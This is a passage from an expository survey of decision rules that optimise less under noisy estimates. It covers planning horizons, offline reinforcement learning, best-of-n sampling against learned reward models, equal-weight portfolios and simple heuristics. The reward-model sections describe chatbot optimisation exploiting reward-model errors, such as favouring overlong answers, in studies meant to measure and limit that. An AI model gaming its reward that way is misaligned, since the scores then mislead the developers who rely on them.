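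Repeated use weakens the bound. Someone who quantilises ten successive decisions separately, each with $q=0.1$, can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harm comes from the whole sequence rather than any single step, the bound on expected harm rises by the same factor. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and that their usefulness depends on choosing a suitable base distribution.

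### Choosing at random among the top options

Someone might hope to escape the optimiser's curse by shortlisting the options with the highest estimates and drawing one by lot. When a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean, this cannot help. Let $g(V)$ be the posterior mean of an option with estimate $V$, and let $V_{(1)}\ge V_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge V_{(m)}$ be the estimates on the shortlist. Then

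$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m g\big(V_{(j)}\big)\;\le\;g\big(V_{(1)}\big),$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The two sides are equal only if every shortlisted option has the same posterior mean. With ten options whose true values and errors are both normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, the averages are as follows.

| Choice | Average true value | Average disappointment | Regret against the Bayes-optimal policy |
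|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| At random from the top two | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| At random from the top three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| At random from the top five | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| At random from all ten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.09 |

Drawing by lot reduces disappointment, but in this case it reduces value by the same amount. A decision maker who picks from all ten at random is not disappointed on average, because she ignores the estimates.

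The lottery can beat choosing the option with the highest estimate when very high estimates mostly come from bad studies. In the earlier example, where one study in ten is bad, a random pick from the ten options with the highest estimates, out of a hundred, is worth about 0.85 on average, compared with 0.15 for the option with the highest estimate. An analyst who knows how the errors arise does better still by choosing the option with the highest posterior mean.

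## Experiments with planners and learned scores

Experiments with computer planners test less aggressive decision rules more directly than proofs or records of past decisions can. The researcher builds the simulated world, so she knows the true value of every plan. She can also vary the strength of optimisation while keeping the imperfect model fixed, and measure how well each setting performs. But she usually finds the best setting by using the true values, which a decision maker outside the laboratory cannot do.

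### Shorter planning horizons

Many of these experiments use a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the decision maker is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. A policy lists the action to take in each state. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A planner therefore looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and 2.5 steps for 0.6.

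Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested planners with a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate them. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner was given data from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. It estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from these runs, then found the best policy in the estimated model for a discount factor $\gamma$ that the researchers chose. For each problem and each amount of data, they repeated this with 1,000 data sets and calculated the average regret against the truly optimal policy.

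An intermediate horizon usually gave the lowest regret. The best discount factor rose as data accumulated, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs, so the best planners looked about three steps ahead instead of a hundred. In a similar test, the model's predicted value for its chosen policy kept rising with the horizon, while the policy's true value rose and then fell.

Their bound has one term for each side of this trade-off. Let $\gamma_0$ be the true discount factor, $R$ the largest reward per step, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $n$ the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. Let $|\Pi_\gamma|$ be the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor $\gamma$ under some set of transition probabilities. If the planner knows the rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ her regret is at most

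$$\frac{(\gamma_0-\gamma)\,R}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

The left term limits the loss from ignoring distant rewards and falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The right term limits the loss from errors in the model and grows with $\gamma$, partly because errors add up over more steps and partly because more policies could be optimal, which worsens the optimiser's curse. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters, so unless two rewards tie, the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal at a long enough horizon.

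The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect but is too loose to give useful numbers. No policy in these problems can lose more than 100, and at $\gamma=0.6$ the left term alone is 97.5. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that for such problems the bound is lowest at an intermediate horizon only when the planner has about 50,000 to 900,000 observations of every action in every state. In the experiments, an intermediate horizon was already best with 3 to 25 such observations.

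Planning with a shorter horizon is equivalent to optimising a corrected model in full, although it looks like a way of optimising less. Suppose the planner keeps the true discount factor $\gamma_0$ but moves all her estimated transition probabilities a fraction $1-w$ of the way towards one common distribution, the same for every state and action. The value of an action is then its reward, plus $w\gamma_0$ times the average value of the next state under the original estimates, plus a term that doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every action. She therefore picks the same policy as a planner who uses the original estimates with a discount factor of $w\gamma_0$. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.6 is equivalent to moving every estimate 39% of the way towards the common distribution.

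A Bayesian would do much the same. If her prior is worth $k$ observations and she has seen each action $n$ times, the usual formula gives her estimates a weight of $w=n/(n+k)$. With ten observations, a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a prior worth about 6.5. As $n$ grows, $w$ approaches one and the best horizon lengthens, as it did in the experiments. (Planning with average probabilities is still not quite the Bayes-optimal policy, because a policy's value is not proportional to the transition probabilities.)

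Jiang and colleagues also found a way to choose the discount factor without knowing the true model. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and evaluated the plan at the full horizon in a model built from the third. Choosing the discount factor with the highest average value gave a regret close to that of the best fixed factor at every sample size. They warn that the method is biased when the third part is small. The test conditions were also favourable, because a table of probabilities can represent any of these worlds exactly. If the model had the wrong form, the models used for planning and evaluation would share the resulting errors, as in the refugee example.

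The pattern also appears when the simulator is exact but the planner can make only a limited number of simulated runs before each decision. On the RockSample benchmark, the best search depth was intermediate, and it increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Noisier plans and simpler policies

Arumugam and colleagues treat a short horizon as one of several ways to limit the policies a planner considers. Let $\Pi$ be the limited set, $V(p)$ the true value of policy $p$ and $\hat V(p)$ its value in the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy of all, $\rho$ the truly best one in $\Pi$, and $\hat\rho$ the one in $\Pi$ that looks best in the model. Then

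$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\rho)\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\rho)\big]+2\max_{p\in\Pi}\big|V(p)-\hat V(p)\big| .$$

A smaller set may leave out the best policies, which raises the bracketed term, but it also leaves the model fewer chances to be badly wrong. Arumugam and colleagues tested three ways of limiting the set:

- Lowering the discount factor reproduced the earlier result on the same kind of random problem. The number of policies that could be optimal grew gradually with the factor, so a small change in the dial had only a small effect.
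- Adding noise to the plan means planning as though each chosen action had a probability $\epsilon$ of giving way to a random one. An intermediate $\epsilon$ had the lowest regret, and the best $\epsilon$ fell as data accumulated. The curves were almost the mirror image of those for the discount factor.
- Simplifying the policy means giving it a smaller neural network. In Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft, they trained a model on 40,000 recorded episodes and then trained policies inside the model. The policies had between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger ones kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they scored worse in the real game.

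Planning with noise is also a form of shrinkage. It pulls the predicted consequences of each action towards the average for all actions in that state, so an action looks outstanding only if the data strongly support it. Only the smaller network clearly reduces the search, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged and rules out complicated ways of exploiting them. Arumugam and colleagues found the best settings for all three methods by scoring policies in the true environment, so their results show that good settings exist but not how to find them.

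Later work moves towards setting the planning horizon from experience. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learns how much error the model accumulates around each state, and plans further ahead where the model is accurate. It learned substantially more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

Planning too far ahead with a learned simulator can still lower returns in 2026 systems. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that simulates a few steps with a neural network, acts, observes the real result and plans again. The best horizon for each of the four tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Compared with the planner's usual six steps, planning 20 steps ahead improved returns on one task but reduced them by 8.8% to 85.8% on the other three, and planning took at least three times as long.

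Better predictions don't always make longer plans safe. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on the TwoRoom task. The version with the smallest error one step ahead was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. One suggested explanation is that a more accurate model distinguishes more sharply between actions, so the planner chooses extreme ones. But the versions also differed in how many past observations they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

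### One improvement step or many

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed record of another player's actions. Most methods alternate between estimating the value of each action, assuming that the current policy chooses all later actions, and changing the policy to favour actions with high estimates. If the estimates were exact, each repetition would improve the policy or leave it no worse.

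Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried stopping after one round. Their one-step method estimates values only for the recorded player's policy, which the data describe directly, then improves that policy once, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. They compared it with a version that repeats the full cycle several times and another that alternates between very small updates to the value estimates and to the policy. The table shows each method's average score over three simulated robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

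| Recorded player | One step | Several full steps | Many small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Partly trained | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Mixture of partly trained and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

Repetition did worse with competent players because the errors behave like a second reward. Let $e(s,a)$ be the error that the data cause in the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose it is the same in every round. The estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is then

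$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)+E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the true value and the sum follows the states and actions that come after. Each new policy seeks out overestimated actions, and the next round of estimates passes their inflated values back to the states that lead to them. This is the optimiser's curse repeated on the same data. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained new value estimates on independent data, the systematic overestimation disappeared, although the estimates still became less accurate as the policy moved away from the record.

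Random players are the exception, as they were in Buckman and colleagues' tests of pessimism. Their record covers more of the alternatives, so the errors are smaller, and a single improvement on a random player doesn't achieve much. In a small grid world, one step beat several when the record covered the noisy states poorly, but several steps did much better when it covered them well enough. *You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) also found that a method with a single round of evaluation was competitive on part of the same benchmark.

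Stopping after one step is a case of optimising less, since it gives up improvements that accurate estimates would have allowed. But it is not more cautious in every way, because its best penalty for departing from the record was usually weaker than the best penalty for the repeated methods. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six penalties for each method in the true environment and kept the best. The one-step method was less sensitive to the choice of penalty, which would matter to someone who has to guess it.

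Five years later, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, divided one large policy change into several small ones, each penalised for moving away from the previous policy. "One step" means something different here, because the value estimates keep updating in every version. On nine tasks, one step scored 67 and four steps scored 69 when the total change was small. The scores were 42 and 80 with a medium change, and 19 and 41 with a large one.

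Small steps may help for much the same reason as stopping early. In the four-step version, the first and most cautious policy supplies the actions for updating the value estimates, so the estimates depend less on actions far from the record. When Choi and colleagues instead tied the later policies to that first one, the average score hardly changed, which suggests that the chain of small moves matters less than the cautious start. With a different method of learning values, longer chains collapsed on two tasks where a single step did well. Choi and colleagues measured all of this in the true environment, so the practical advantage of small steps is that they work with a wider range of settings.

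### Optimising a learned score

Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the chatbot's answers against that model's scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so the study treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it from 90,000 of them.

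The simplest way to optimise such a score is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot drafts $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers $\pi$ and the original one $\pi_0$:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}},\qquad\text{which for best-of-}n\text{ is}\qquad \sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}} .$$

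The true score, measured from the chatbot's starting level, followed the curve

$$d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the slope $a-2bd$ to zero puts the peak at $d=a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

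How much harm over-optimisation does depends heavily on $b$. The table uses made-up coefficients, with $a=1$ in both cases.

| n | d | True gain if b = 0.2 | True gain if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

A developer with the better reward model loses very little by drawing 60,000 answers instead of 1,000, because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$. With the worse model, the gain peaks at about 12 answers and is nearly gone by 1,000. If she doesn't know which model she has, drawing 100 answers keeps her regret against the best $n$ to at most 0.17, while with 1,000 it could reach 0.56.

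For reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, the curve was $d(a-b\log d)$, with a peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when the judgements of the language model GPT-4 are treated as the truth. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

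Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For instance, a model that has learned to favour longer answers may keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Heavy-tailed errors could also remove the gain (see the section on Bayesian corrections).

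Optimising less and improving the target both helped in this study. Stopping near the peak avoided the fall in true score. Penalising divergence had the same effect as stopping early, but did not raise the true score attainable at a given distance. Larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, so there was little to gain from optimising their scores.

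Finding the peak required measuring the true score. Since $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, a developer could predict them for a new size, but only after measuring true scores for other sizes. Instead of stopping, a developer can collect fresh judgements during training and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it $k$ times would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final true score, assuming that the coefficients stay fixed and that the distances covered in each round can be summed. They had not tested this prediction.

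### Best-of-n sampling and pessimism

The curve describes what happened in one set of experiments. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove when best-of-$n$ sampling must go wrong and propose a rule that avoids it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the chatbot's ordinary answers. Best-of-$n$ makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the chosen answer is therefore at most

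$$\sqrt n\,\varepsilon .$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.03 for ten answers, 0.32 for a thousand and 1, the whole scale, for ten thousand. A reward model that is very accurate on ordinary answers therefore doesn't limit the regret once $n$ is large enough. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

Drawing too few answers is costly as well, because there may be no good one among them. Let $C$ measure how much more often an ideal chatbot gives its answers than the real one does. If the real chatbot gives a good answer one time in 50 and the ideal one always does, $C$ is 50. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret against the ideal chatbot is at most

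$$\frac Cn+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon .$$

An intermediate $n$ is best. If the ideal chatbot makes all good answers more likely by about the same factor, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ comes close to the best guarantee any method can give. If the factors vary widely, the guarantee for best-of-$n$ is only of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while another method can achieve order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

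That other method is a form of pessimism. It gives answer $y$, with score $\hat r(y)$, the probability

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

and sets the cut-off $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.02$. The cut-off is then 0.8. Answers below it are never chosen, and above it the boost rises in a straight line to ten times the original probability for a score of 1. A quantiliser would give every answer above its cut-off the same boost.

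This rule maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the original distribution. The penalty (the chi-squared divergence) is the one that limits how much the reward model's errors can matter, so the rule in effect maximises a cautious estimate of the true score. Its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

which is smallest at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$. Once there are enough drafts, the guarantee doesn't depend on their number, because more drafts only make the rule follow its target distribution more closely.

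Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Under best-of-$n$, accuracy first rose and then fell as $n$ grew, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Accuracy did not fall under the pessimistic rule. In several comparisons, though not as a general rule, its best result was also higher than that of best-of-$n$.

The gain here came from changing what the program maximises instead of limiting its search, so the search can run for any length of time. But the best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, and the developer knows neither for a new question, so she still has to tune $\beta$ on questions with known answers. Once she has found a good $\beta$, a large computing budget can no longer ruin the results.

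### How far to go with a given amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, link the dial to something a developer does know, the number $M$ of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers suits any given question. Let $K=d^2$ be the largest divergence the developer allows. The average gain over the original chatbot is then at most

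$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The limit on the right comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the question, and the data contain no information about any others. Even someone who knew which of those answers was best could not gain more than this limit on average. Allowing a divergence much above $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit.

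The experiments repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true score, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true score, and it held for noisy labels and for two optimisation methods. It implies that each additional comparison helps less. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 24%.

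Aouad and colleagues say that a larger divergence risks over-optimisation, but their theorem shows only when further optimisation stops helping. The ceiling stays level beyond $\log(pM)$, and in the cases they construct to show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, a developer who optimises without limit keeps her gain.

Using the formula to decide how much to optimise also requires a value for $p$, which is hard to measure. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful limit corresponds to choosing the best of about 1.6 million answers if $p=1$, but only about 1,600 if $p=0.001$.

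## Track records in investment, prediction and product testing

The researchers who tested planners knew the true value of every plan because they had built the environment it ran in. Nobody knows the true values in a stock market or a shop, but a record of real decisions can still show which of two rules did better. Investment records are especially useful because the earnings of any portfolio, including one that nobody held, can be calculated from past prices. But the record cannot show how far either rule fell short of the Bayes-optimal policy, which depends on a prior and a model that nobody has.

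### Equal weights against fourteen models

The simplest investment rule is to divide the money equally among the $N$ assets on offer. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 models of optimal portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly returns. For each model, they estimated the inputs from 120 months of data, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month (*1/N*, 2006 draft). They then moved the 120-month window forward by a month and repeated the process until the data ended.

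They scored the rules on the Sharpe ratio, on the guaranteed return that an investor would find equally attractive, and on turnover, the amount of trading a rule requires. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weighting on any measure. The models included plug-in optimisation and several methods designed to cope with noise, such as Bayesian shrinkage and a rule by Kan and Zhou. The model with the best Sharpe ratios minimised variance, did not use expected returns, and banned short sales (bets that a price will fall). Even its lead over equal weighting was not statistically significant in any of the seven data sets.

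The draft illustrates the problem with two assets that each have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, plug-in optimisation puts 635% of her money into it and −535% into the other. She expects a return of 14.4% and gets 8% on average, so her disappointment is 6.4 percentage points. Her regret is smaller, because the best portfolio here, an even split, also returns 8% on average. But her portfolio has a volatility of 26% instead of 20%, which, with a risk aversion of 1, is equivalent to losing 1.4 points of return a year.

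DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated how much data plug-in optimisation would need before it beat equal weighting. For values typical of the American stock market, the answer was about 3,000 months with 25 assets and more than 6,000 with 50. The formulas for the cost of estimation noise explain why the figures are so large. Let $S$ be the highest available Sharpe ratio and $S_e$ that of the equal-weight portfolio. If the investor knows the covariances and holds the best total amount of the equal-weight portfolio, plug-in optimisation beats it only when the number of months $T$ satisfies

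$$T>\frac{N}{S^2-S_e^2}.$$

With 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, optimisation needs 3,086 months of data. If the best ratio were 0.25 instead of 0.15, 520 months would be enough. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the result as a story that optimisation needs five hundred years of data. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* criticises that story as too neat. The five hundred years, or 6,000 months, was calculated for one rule, 50 assets and one set of assumed Sharpe ratios.

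The gap between the two ratios might look much larger in the draft's own data, but the optimiser's curse inflates the higher one. For portfolios of American industrial sectors, the optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3848 over the whole sample, compared with 0.1876 for equal weights. DeMiguel and colleagues treat the difference as the loss from naive diversification when there is no estimation error. That overstates the loss, because they chose the optimised portfolio to maximise the ratio over the same months they used to score it. The equal-weight portfolio involved no such choice, so its ratio is not inflated in this way.

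### What the investment tests can detect

The comparison has little power to detect small differences. In the significance test that the draft uses, the standard error of the difference between two Sharpe ratios is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of months tested and $\rho$ the correlation between the two portfolios' returns. With 30 years of results and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.053, so one rule must lead by about 0.10 to be significantly better. A rule with a true lead of 0.03 would need some 4,300 months for an even chance of reaching significance. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) accordingly describes the differences that DeMiguel and his co-authors found as statistically insignificant. The results are good evidence that optimising on ten years of data brings no large, dependable gain. They are poor evidence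 that equal weighting is better.

These results also don't show that equal weighting is close to the best possible. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal weights can beat the estimated optimal portfolio while remaining far from the true one. DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they used equal weighting only as a benchmark and did not advocate it. They concluded that researchers should work on better estimates of expected returns.

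Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) blamed the poor results of optimised portfolios on their inputs. Averages over a short rolling window often imply returns that no sensible investor would expect, and an optimiser that uses them unadjusted will choose a bad portfolio. With longer samples, or simple assumptions that were merely plausible, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights on new data. In a 2025 restatement, they still argue that optimisation adds value when investors apply it thoughtfully, though this claim depends heavily on what counts as thoughtful.

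The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An investor who replaces a noisy ten-year average with a plausible guess is using a prior. She accepts some bias in exchange for much less variance, then optimises in full. The reply has two weaknesses. Anyone who writes down plausible returns for a test on past decades may be influenced by knowing how those decades turned out. And when DeMiguel and his co-authors let their window grow, keeping all the earlier months, their results hardly changed, so somewhat longer samples may not be enough.

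The value of optimising also depends on whether the investor can forecast. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, find that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising, and that the gain grows as they consider more assets. DeMiguel and colleagues had found that optimisation needs a small number of assets to beat equal weights. These findings can both be right. With $N$ unrelated assets that each have a monthly Sharpe ratio of $s$, and $T$ months of data, Kan and Zhou's condition for plug-in optimisation to beat the riskless asset becomes $s^2>1/T$, which doesn't depend on $N$. Adding assets multiplies the gain if the condition holds and the loss if it doesn't. With 120 months of data, each asset needs a monthly Sharpe ratio above about 0.09 to meet the condition.

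In later tests, optimised portfolios have sometimes beaten equal weights and sometimes lost to them. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), Kirby and Ostdiek proposed two strategies in 2012, based only on estimated volatilities or on reward-to-risk ratios, that beat equal weights even after trading costs. Haley (2025) compared an optimised portfolio with equal weights in eleven sectors. The optimised portfolio did significantly better in all eleven on a measure of shortfall, though the conditions for its success seemed to vary by sector.

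Researchers have tested many investment rules against equal weighting. They are more likely to publish a new rule if it wins on the handful of data sets they try, so the published wins are probably exaggerated. Li, in a paper on sample selection and equal weighting, took 13 rules that others had claimed could beat equal weights and proposed judging them by their combined results over many data sets instead of a few.

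*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) offers a reason why equal weights are hard to beat. The portfolio with the lowest variance has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. If every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum $\lambda$, then $\Sigma\mathbf 1=\lambda\mathbf 1$, so $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1/\lambda$ and the weights are equal. Every asset then contributes the same amount to the risk of the equal-weight portfolio. The paper finds that many real data sets come close to meeting this condition. It does not hold, even approximately, for two assets with volatilities of 20% and 30% and a correlation of 0.5. Equal weights then give a volatility of 21.8%, compared with 19.6% for the lowest-variance portfolio, which puts 86% into the less volatile asset.

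Where the condition holds, an investor who splits her money evenly has the minimum-variance portfolio without having calculated it. Minimising variance ignores expected returns, so her portfolio is Bayes-optimal only if she has no reason to expect more from one asset than from another. The same paper proposes a method that adapts its weights, and reports that it consistently beat the benchmark models one month ahead. A better method may therefore improve on equal weights even when they are nearly optimal.

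### Equal weights in prediction

As with portfolios, someone making a prediction can give every predictor the same weight instead of using regression to find the weights that would have worked best on past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that models with fitted weights beat expert intuition at tasks such as predicting students' grades, and that "improper" models with equal weights did too. He also used equal weights to work out which bullet the Denver police should use, a problem with no known right answer to check against.

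His best-known example predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. Harford (2026) reports in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that all 12 unhappy couples in one data set argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the rule was right for 40 of 42. Guessing "happy" every time would have been right for 30. The example shows that a crude rule can work very well, but it has only 42 couples and no regression to compare with the rule, so it doesn't show that fitted weights would have been worse.

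*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's broader claim that equal weights will probably predict new cases as accurately as a regression that was optimal on the original cases. One reason is that the exact weights often matter very little. Suppose the ideal weights on two equally scaled predictors are 2 and 1, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.5. The equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal score. Even if the predictors are unrelated, the correlation is 0.95. A regression on few cases can easily produce weights that are further from the ideal than equal weights are.

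Equal weighting ignores the data about the weights, but the forecaster must already know which predictors belong in the formula and whether to add or subtract each one. If the ideal weights on two unrelated predictors are 2 and −1, adding the predictors together gives a score that has a correlation of only 0.32 with the ideal one. Dawes's couples were easy to classify partly because everyone already knew that arguments are a bad sign.

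### Spotting active customers

Shops often want to know which past customers are still active. A standard statistical model, the Pareto/NBD, assumes that each customer buys at random times, at her own steady average rate, until she drops out, also at random. It estimates how these rates vary between customers. Many managers instead use a hiatus rule, which counts a customer as inactive if she hasn't bought anything for a set time, such as nine months.

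In 2008 Wübben and von Wangenheim compared the two methods on records from three businesses. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and tested both methods on the next 40. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, report the share of customers each method classified correctly.

| Business | Hiatus rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
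| Music | 77% | 77% |

The simple cut-offs and the complicated model drew on different information, so comparing them was not quite a test of simplicity alone. Experienced managers had recommended the cut-offs, which therefore reflected years of watching customers, while the model had only 40 weeks of data.

The percentages also measure accuracy, not profit. If a catalogue costs $1 to send and an active customer will bring in $20 on average, the shop should send it to anyone with more than a 5% chance of being active. The model estimates that chance, while a hiatus rule only classes each customer as active or inactive. A shop could therefore earn more by using the model's probabilities than by sending catalogues only to customers the hiatus rule classes as active, even when the rule is more accurate.

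*A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* later tested forecasts of how much a customer will buy, whether she will buy at all, whether she will be among the best customers, and when she will next buy. The models outperformed the simple rules. The two studies suggest only that a good rule of thumb can match a fitted model at one task in some businesses, not that simple rules predict better.

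### The bias bias

Brighton and Gigerenzer use the customer study to illustrate what they call the bias bias, a tendency to prefer models with little bias while paying little or no attention to variance. The Pareto/NBD model is meant to describe how customers behave, so it should have low bias. The hiatus rule is crude, but it has at most one number to set, so it barely changes from sample to sample. Analysts who judge models by how realistic they look, or how well they fit the data they already have, will tend to overlook this stability.

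Brighton and Gigerenzer's most careful evidence concerns a rule called take-the-best, which predicts which of two German cities is larger from nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has an airport, a university or a top football team. The rule ranks the facts by validity, the share of correct predictions among the pairs where the fact applies to only one city. For a new pair, it goes down the list to the first fact that applies to only one of the two cities and predicts from that fact alone. Brighton and Gigerenzer drew samples from the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, fitted several methods to each sample and tested them on the remaining cities. Across 5,000 random splits at each sample size, take-the-best predicted better than logistic regression, decision trees, a neural network and three other methods at nearly all sizes.

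One of the losing methods differed from take-the-best only in how it ranked the facts. It calculated each fact's validity from the pairs that the facts higher up the list had left undecided. This greedy version produces the same kind of list with the same number of parameters and always fits the sample at least as well, but it predicted worse, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference. The likely explanation is variance, since the greedy version estimates each validity from fewer pairs as it moves down the list.

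Brighton and Gigerenzer accept that, averaged over all possible problems, no method predicts better than any other, so whether simple rules predict better depends on which problems people face. In replies to referees of a later article, Brighton wrote that he was not entirely convinced by general claims about the benefits of simple models.

### Brighton's case against optimality

That article, *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020), argues that being rational does not mean optimising. Calling a decision optimal requires a probability for everything relevant to it. In problems such as regulating banks or choosing investments, Brighton argues, nobody has such probabilities, and an analyst who invents them is solving a different problem. But the analyst can still measure how well different methods predict cases they haven't seen. If one method has a lower error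 than another, it is more rational for that problem, even if nobody knows the lowest possible error.

One of Brighton's examples is a burglar in Baltimore County who committed 15 burglaries while living at a single address. Guessing that he lived at the average position of his crimes misses by about 1.5 km. A probability model, in which crimes become rarer with distance from home, finds the address almost exactly. Brighton then gave both methods random subsets of the crimes. With fewer than nine crimes, the average position was the better guess, because the model's answer varied widely between subsets.

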